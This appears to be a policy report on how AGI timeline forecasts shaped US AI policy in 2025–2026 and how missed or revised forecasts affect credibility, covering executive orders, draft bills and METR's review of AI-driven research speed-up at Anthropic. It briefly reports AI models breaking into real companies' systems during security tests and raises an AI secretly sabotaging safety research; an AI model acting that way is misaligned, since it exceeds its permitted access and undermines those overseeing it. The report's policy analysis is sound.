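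This is the clearest example of an official body basing a policy proposal on AGI. The proposal makes much more sense if AGI is near. The original Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb, and a government would be unlikely to start a similar crash programme for a technology it expected to be fifty years away. But Congress didn't create the programme, so the claim that AGI is near reached the commission's report without changing the law.

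Two months later President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. At the launch, Masayoshi Son predicted that AGI was close. Hanna and Bender conclude that promises of AGI motivated Stargate, and they may well be right about some of the investors. But Stargate is weaker evidence about government policy than it looks, because the money was private and Trump's role was mainly to host the launch and offer help with permits and power. A company could also build data centres without believing Son's prediction, because they can earn money from ordinary AI products.

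Hanna and Bender also think these promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Companies had a simpler reason to want the ban, even if AGI were impossible, because it would have spared them from complying with fifty sets of rules.

Later that year Trump pursued the same aim with an executive order, which he justified without mentioning a date for AGI. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins by claiming that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". A politician can say the same about steel or shipbuilding. Politicians can cite the race with China whenever the two countries compete over something valuable, and AGI only makes winning more important.

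Trump eventually started a programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project. He launched it, as the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission (Donald Trump, 2025)*. Its purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI, using the government's supercomputers and data, rather than to build AGI.

A few weeks later, in December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, a decision that is harder to reconcile with a race to AGI. Supporters of such sales say they keep China dependent on American technology, which could be a good strategy in a long commercial contest. But selling China the chips would make little sense if the first country to build AGI were going to gain a decisive military advantage within three years.

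### Officials who said AGI wasn't near

Some officials dismissed concerns about safety or the idea that AGI was imminent. In February 2025 Vice-President Vance told the Paris AI summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". That August, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, Trump's adviser David Sacks said that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

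Judging by the dates, the belief that AGI was far away probably did not cause the Trump administration to deregulate. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it in his first week back in office, long before GPT-5 came out. Sacks and Krishnan were defending a policy that already existed. Trump also had other reasons to deregulate, including a general dislike of regulation and of Biden's policies.

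US policy on AI changed a good deal in 2026. *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three camps in the White House. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted tighter restrictions because it feared that foreign adversaries could turn the best models into weapons. Sacks wanted to leave companies free to innovate and compete. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred a compromise in which companies would voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. None of these positions depends on when AGI will arrive.

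Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government 90 days to review new models. He called off the ceremony that morning, saying he worried the order would hold back the United States in the AI race. Gao cites reports that Trump had just spoken to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. On 2 June he signed a softer version that asked for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

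The full text of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) never mentions AGI. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models need attention by measuring how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

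On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign users from Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, citing ways around its safeguards that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The dispute ended after Anthropic agreed to block more requests and pass them to a weaker model. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes one of the institute's fellows, Adam Thierer, who saw a "vibe shift" in the administration and thought its first priority was now "taking down Anthropic". The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since February, when Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, so hostility toward the company is a plausible alternative explanation for the ban. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because late in June OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and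 officials approved each customer.

The White House's public position still seemed unchanged. In late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that governments shouldn't set ground rules. A few days later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading AI companies, who promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding". On the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

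Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers all AI, including a chatbot the government unveiled that day to help people navigate public services. The order is therefore not a forecast about AI, though it might look like the most complete official acceptance of short timelines so far.

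More practical changes followed. Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that he gave it the job of coordinating federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI. His administration had earlier asked American companies not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but it dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By early December the task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

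By late 2026 the administration had largely abandoned its hostility to oversight, but it's much less clear that it had changed its mind about when AGI would arrive. Officials could see what the models could already do to computer networks, and that was enough reason to want to inspect them.

### Autumn 2026

Many AGI timelines became much shorter that autumn, especially after METR's report in November. The military news site Defense One ran a headline that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year" (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January.

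Three substantial bills on frontier AI were before Congress by 4 December. Each would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
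| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Models must meet government standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |

Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, which shows how much that practice has changed since the Paris speech.

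Much of this activity came before the new forecasts and so can't be credited to them. Trahan had introduced the original FRONTIER Act with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, months earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had already described three Senate proposals in mid-September, one of them Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence. MONITOR and the SAFE draft came out only a couple of weeks after the November forecasts, and bills this long usually take longer than that to write.

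The strongest rival cause is the series of incidents that summer and autumn in which AI models broke into real companies' systems, several of them during security tests. A legislator could object to these break-ins without holding any view about AGI. The incidents also fit the contents of the bills. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits the break-ins, and all three bills would let someone outside the company examine a model.

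Voters had other complaints about AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. A post-election analysis in Transformer found that AI seemed to have decided few races beyond some local contests and ballot measures. These worries probably made politicians keener to be seen acting on AI, but a parent worried about chatbots has no obvious reason to want evaluators inside Anthropic.

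None of these causes explains the most unusual part of the SAFE draft, which would let the regulator hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. That power is useful mainly if AI may soon be able to improve itself without people. Dario Amodei had spent the autumn calling for the industry to pace its progress for that reason, and people now call this part of the bill "pacing". Of the measures discussed here that officials have proposed since 2023, this clause and the commission's AGI programme most clearly reflect a belief that AGI is near.

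The same draft would wait 18 months before most of its measures took effect. If Trump signed it on 3 January 2027, the day the new Congress meets, they would start in July 2028. The invented forecaster from the beginning of this report gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 15% chance in 2028. If the chance for 2028 is spread evenly over the year, the chance that AGI comes before most of the law does is

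10% + ½ × 15% = 17.5%

If Congress took a year to pass the bill, they would start in July 2029, and the chance would be

25% + ½ × 12% = 31%

That forecaster is fairly moderate. If Daniel Kokotajlo is right about 2027, the power to prevent fully automated AI research would probably come too late.

The bill partly addresses the delay, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. But the Secretary would have to know when to use that power, and evaluators who haven't started work couldn't advise on that. Legislators habitually give regulators time to hire people and write rules, so the delay doesn't prove that the sponsors disbelieve the forecasts. Still, someone who expected superintelligence next year would surely have tried to shorten the delay first.

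### Counting on a shock

The events of 2026 are also relevant to a common plan among people who expect AGI soon, which is to draft measures that no legislature would pass today and assume that some frightening event will make them possible. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that this is a poor bet. He compares it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications along the German border. France had a clear wake-up call in the 1930s and worked harder on the line, but the German army went round it.

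He warns that the shock may never come, because safeguards might stop the small disasters and let through only a very large one, and because people ignore near misses. Job losses may build up so slowly that they don't make headlines until it's too late. If a shock does come, people may not notice that AI was involved. After a large cyberattack, for example, governments might deal with the failed power grid first and learn months later how the hackers had become so capable.

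A less relevant shock could also come first. A faked video that crashes the stock market would produce laws about faked videos. Mass layoffs would bring unions and employers into policy negotiations, and these groups may see today's AI policy experts as part of the problem. Leicht thinks politicians mostly make up their minds about AI the first time they have to think about it, so a later, more relevant shock would matter less.

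He seems to have been too pessimistic about the first part. The break-ins of 2026 were close to what he calls near-misses, since they caused nothing like a catastrophe, yet they got plenty of attention. Nobody had to wait for an investigation to learn that AI was responsible, because the companies disclosed many of the incidents themselves. He may not have expected an AI to do the hacking in a test its own developer was running.

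His worry about the response seems to have held up better. He predicted that after an AI-assisted cyberattack, officials would raise firewalls and regulate infrastructure security but pay less attention to the models. Much of Trump's June order does that. It sets 30-day deadlines for protecting military and civilian networks, while access to the models is voluntary. Better network security is useful, but it would do little against an AI that was secretly sabotaging safety research at the company that built it.

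Some evidence also supports his fear of having only one chance. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) thought the bill was weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Once Congress has passed one AI law, its members may feel that they have dealt with AI.

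Leicht advises improving the ability to trace harms back to AI and making allies among people who care about other harms, such as unions and AI ethicists. This is sensible whatever the date of AGI. It also suggests that forecasts had a more modest role, influencing the content of legislation without creating the opportunity for it. People who expected dangerous AI had spent years writing proposals and training staff, so there was something to put in a bill when the break-ins happened.

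### On the agenda

Claims of imminent danger have changed what officials discuss. They helped put extinction into speeches by the heads of the UN and the European Commission, and they probably narrowed the focus of a summit on AI to the most capable models. The effect has outlasted the speeches. Britain's testing institute dates from the Bletchley summit and still examines American models. The American institute founded the same month, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set limits on the pace of progress under the SAFE draft.

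It is harder to say how much of this was due to the predicted date. The 2026 warnings gave one, unlike those in 2023, but officials had also seen the incidents, which came first. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Panic about what AI has just done can look the same from outside as panic about what it will do next year, and senators may not separate the two. A break-in makes a short timeline easier to believe, and believing it makes the break-in more alarming.

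Researchers could separate the effects of incidents and forecasts a little by counting the questions legislators asked witnesses at hearings, which nobody seems to have done. If legislators asked more about particular incidents than about how many years were left until AGI, the incidents probably mattered more than the forecasts, and vice versa.

### In binding law

There is much less evidence of policy change here. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE are still proposals, and SAFE is only a discussion draft. Existing federal rules come mostly from executive orders and voluntary agreements, which a president can easily drop, as Trump dropped Biden's.

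California and the European Union have passed binding laws. A year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed a narrower bill that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control over AI among those risks. Bareis and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about extinction, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code.

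That is a direct route from the warnings to a legal duty, or something close to one. But the European and Californian rules respond to the danger in those warnings, not to the predicted date. They apply to models that companies were already selling, and they would be just as reasonable if AGI were thirty years away. The pacing clause in SAFE would be the first American federal law to depend on AGI arriving much sooner than that. It would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and he said in September that he would never stifle AI.

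## What happens to credibility when the forecasts move

If someone warns that AGI is dangerous and predicts the year it will arrive, listeners may stop believing in the danger when that year passes without AGI, even though a late arrival wouldn't make it any safer.

Weather warnings provide some of the best measurements of how false alarms affect the response to later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The most likely explanation is that people are slower to take shelter after several false alarms.

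The evidence from tornado warnings only partly supports the worry that missed AGI forecasts damage credibility. People in tornado country hear many warnings and learn from experience how many are false alarms, whereas AGI will arrive once, if at all. And if a forecast gives AGI a 25% chance by some year, the year passing without AGI doesn't make it a false alarm, because the forecaster thought that was the more likely result. But the public hears dates from many people and may not keep track of who said what, so one campaigner's missed date could damage another's credibility.

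Climate campaigners have a similar problem with deadlines. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require deep cuts in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, and some politicians and activists turned this into a claim that the world had twelve years left. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) urged the IPCC to challenge such rhetoric openly. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure any loss of trust.

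A climate deadline also differs from an AGI timeline because it is a last date for acting, not a forecast of an event. Damage from warming builds up gradually, so the target could be out of reach by 2030 without any dramatic event. It would be easier to notice that AGI had not arrived. The closest equivalent to a climate deadline in AI is the "point of no return", after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project records that in November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a roughly 50% chance that this point would come by 2030, but even in 2031 people may not be able to tell whether it has.

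### How much trust a missed date should cost

The cost should depend on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose a listener trusts a forecaster and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI, the listener should lower their trust in the forecaster as follows:

| Chance the forecaster gave AGI by the end of 2028 | Trust in the forecaster beforehand | Trust afterwards |
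|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

The first result, for example, is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) ≈ 0.43

A forecaster who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2028 rightly loses little credibility if it doesn't arrive. But if newspapers reported the forecast as "expert expects AGI in 2028", most readers will judge the forecaster as if they had been confident. Much of the false-alarm problem therefore arises because the public hears forecasts without their probabilities.

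### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project has explained its revisions in unusual detail. It uses several milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research. The project defines AGI as AI that can match leading human experts at nearly every mental task.

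| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| | April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | around the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
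| | November 2026 | during 2027 | during 2027 |

Both forecasters moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The reasons for the two moves were quite different.

The lengthening came mostly from repairs to the forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions using Lifland's estimates for each input. The date for a superhuman coder, an older milestone similar to the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of these five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up its own development before coding was fully automated. The old model had ignored that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added another. The last year came from updated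 inputs, and only 0.6 years of it reflected slower progress than the team had expected.

For most of 2025, the model gave a date that was years too early by the team's own later standards, and readers had no easy way to know. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder in April 2025 was 2030, later than the model's, because he suspected that the model had mistakes nobody had found.

The first move back came from new evidence. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new AI models had kept to a fast trend on METR's measure of the length of coding tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a simple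 exponential trend this second change alone brings the date forward by

1.6 × 4 ≈ 6 months

The milestone stayed the same, and Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would reach it can still turn out to be wrong. Even so, lowering a requirement after seeing an impressive model can look like moving the goalposts.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that extrapolated from estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, instead of from task lengths. Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the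 date would be November 2027.

By then Lifland's median was just over two years later than Kokotajlo's, but he was much less certain. He gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A forecast this broad may be an honest description of what he knew, but almost nothing that happens before 2070 could show that it was wrong.

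### A delay in the headlines

In January 2026 the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date for catastrophe. The AI Futures Project complained that the coverage confused modes with medians and that several articles had mistaken the dates on its website for Kokotajlo's. Those dates were based on Lifland's more conservative inputs, which was noted in a corner of the page. The team changed the display to use Kokotajlo's inputs.

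The articles were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026. The change looks like three and a half years if measured from the middle of 2027 instead of his old median, and seven and a half if 2027 is compared with Lifland's new median. Readers judging whether the team had been overconfident deserved the smaller number, but two and a half years is still a large change in nine months.

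Sriram Krishnan's anger at having been misled is the clearest example of the team losing goodwill over a revision. But he had dismissed imminent AGI months earlier, so the revision may have confirmed his opinion more than it changed it. Nobody seems to have measured how the headlines affected ordinary readers' trust, or whether those readers heard that the forecasts moved back again in April.

### Grading the scenario

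*AI 2027* made many predictions about 2025 that people could check a year later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the numerical predictions had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later added that data up to July suggested about 75%, and in August they estimated 70–90%.

The scenario showed AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These are only extrapolations, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power to push the dates back somewhat.

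Individual predictions varied widely around that average. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year, more than the scenario's $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers seemed to be on schedule, such as the prediction that AI assistants would struggle to attract regular users.

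Forecasters who grade their own work also have to choose a method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but the median for individual predictions was 84%. The length of coding tasks was growing at 66% of the pace in a graph the team had originally shared, but that graph contained an error, and the growth was 104% of the pace their model implied. They reported all of these figures and explained which they preferred, so readers can disagree with the choice, though an outside grader would still have been more convincing.

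### Who was too slow

A team whose scenario had AI progressing too fast could still have been more accurate than other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd thinks that when they predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen.

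Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

This is good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on tests and sales. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since these are the measures on which AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Cautious forecasters also look worse after a period of fast progress than they would after a lull.

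AI researchers greatly underestimated how soon AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences when this would happen, giving the Millennium Prize problems as examples. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

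Researchers' answers about AGI also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The AI Futures Project points out that researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. If machines could do every task better than people, it is hard to see why the last occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable. Either respondents took the second question to include practical obstacles, or many of them hadn't thought about it for long.

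Sceptics can also make claims that are hard to refute. Salvaggio cited the 76% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who doubted that current methods would scale to AGI. They gave no date, so nobody can judge their prediction too early or too late. If a company does build AGI, they can say it needed something new, even if the company says it only scaled up what it had.

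### Anthropic's date

In March 2025, Anthropic made a much bolder forecast, telling the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what would show the forecast to be wrong. It says powerful AI should be able to automate AI research, most remote scientific research within a given company, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

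Redwood's author put the chance of success at about 6%, because existing trends pointed to a later date. They also couldn't tell how confident Anthropic was, because "we expect" suggests more than 50%, but Anthropic's leaders had also used words like "could". If Anthropic meant about 50%, missing the date once would be weak evidence against its judgement. Dario Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025, and Redwood's author thought this hadn't come true.

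Anthropic had made few other predictions for the period before early 2027, so Redwood's author wrote some on its behalf. These predicted that if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027, research engineers would be working almost three times as fast in June 2026 and about five times as fast in September, and AI would completely automate their work in December.

As of December, it is hard to tell how accurate this schedule has been. In October, some of Anthropic's staff reported working twelve times as fast with AI, far ahead of schedule, but a survey at OpenAI implies a speed-up of perhaps 1.3 times, which would be far behind. Intermediate predictions help only if people agree beforehand how to measure the outcomes.

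### METR's report from inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR, which normally tests AI models from outside, got access to Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

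METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, an index of benchmark scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

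Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. We can get the same figure by giving AI 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The speed-up was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

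The December 2025 corrections to the model lengthened its timelines, partly by lowering its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The new model's forecast for that period then turned out to be too slow. The team was right to fix the old model's real mistakes, but correcting a model can still make its forecasts less accurate.

Others also brought their dates forward, including Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor changes to his forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, because he had already believed what the companies were saying. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and later worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

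### Objections to the new dates

The headline figure of 1.9 depends on several choices. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI is still responsible for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by only 1.3 times.

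Readers also can't check the evidence that persuaded METR most. Anthropic redacted more than half of it, saying it could help other developers. METR lists what it had to leave out and admits that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR has contradicted Anthropic before, which is some reason to trust it. In May METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey in it provided little evidence. But an outsider who believes the November report still relies on METR's judgement of documents the public can't see.

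In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report wouldn't justify the new forecasts even if it were accurate. He first wrote an explanation that largely endorsed the report, then changed his mind. His main objection is that METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step. They think AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to match experts in other fields, where tasks are vaguer and feedback is slower. METR's report has no evidence about that step, so someone who doubted it in October has no more reason to accept it in December.

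This is a strong objection to the 35–65% probability of AGI before 2028, but a weak one to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, because that milestone is about AI research. We also can't use the objection to estimate how long the next step would take.

Tadepalli also thinks METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, but not in what it uses for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. He calculates that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

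Tadepalli also considers the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported, which he and others had used to explain the acceleration. These reached twelve times in October, in informal polls answered with emoji. If AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power to keep the latest models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, enough to make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

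Multiplying his two figures gives

1.24 × 1.12 ≈ 1.4

which falls well short of 1.9 but happens to equal METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models. Tadepalli expects the true effect of AI to be higher than 1.12, so this isn't his estimate. It does show that his explanation is easier to accept if the acceleration was smaller than the headline figure.

### Updating and making excuses

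After the METR report, a forecaster who revised their predictions would have been more trustworthy than one who refused to revise anything. But changing a date can also protect a claim from ever being proved wrong, and outsiders can find it hard to tell that from a revision based on evidence.

One test of a forecaster's credibility is whether the revisions go in both directions, because someone who expects to believe in an earlier date next month should already believe in it today. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that some private information would probably move him towards shorter timelines within a few months, which breaks this rule slightly unless he also saw a smaller chance of a larger move the other way. His forecasts since April 2025 have moved both later and earlier, which is a good sign, but over a longer period they mostly moved earlier. By Lifland's reconstruction, his median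 for AGI went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. That suggests he kept reacting too little to the progress he saw, which is a different mistake from the one people usually accuse him of.

The familiar accusation is that AGI is always a few years away. A revised forecast doesn't cancel the old one, so we can still score it. Imagine someone who says every two years that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in the next two. If those chances are right, the probability of five misses in a row is

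0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

After ten years we should trust this forecaster much less, even though no single miss proved much. We can soon check Kokotajlo's older forecasts in the same way. In February 2024 he gave even odds that AGI would arrive within about three years, or by about February 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will be one miss at even odds, regardless of what he has said since.

A revision becomes an excuse when it changes what would count as failure. Someone might replace the median with the most likely year, or decide afterwards that AGI meant something easier. Attaching conditions to a forecast can have the same effect. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as they could. This is reasonable for people asking governments to slow AI down, since they shouldn't lose credibility for getting what they wanted. But some small slowdown will probably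 have happened somewhere by the end of 2028, and if a superhuman AI researcher hasn't appeared by then, it will be tempting to blame the slowdown.

Forecasters can prevent this by estimating how much delay each kind of slowdown would cause before it happens. Lifland estimated that the waiting period Amodei proposed would cause a delay of about two months. A delay that short could explain an arrival in early 2028 instead of late 2027, but not one in 2030.

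### What to publish in advance

Forecasters who want people to trust a revision should already have published a definition of what they are predicting that an opponent would accept, and a date by which they will admit they were wrong if it hasn't happened. Redwood's author had to supply both for Anthropic. The definition should specify who decides whether AI has met it, because companies may have models that outsiders can't test. Even a threshold that a company sets itself can cause disputes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

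Forecasters should also give a probability for each year, including the chance that AGI doesn't arrive for decades. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. Those two numbers are more useful for judging him than his median, because we can see from them how surprised he should be if AGI arrives early or late.

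The next predictions cover the months before AGI and were chosen because people with different timelines disagree about them. Kokotajlo also listed what would change his mind, saying he would move his date earlier if AI companies' revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026 and later if it only doubled. The project had put that revenue at around $20 billion, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion. When he moved his date earlier, he was therefore doing what he had committed to before the figures came in.

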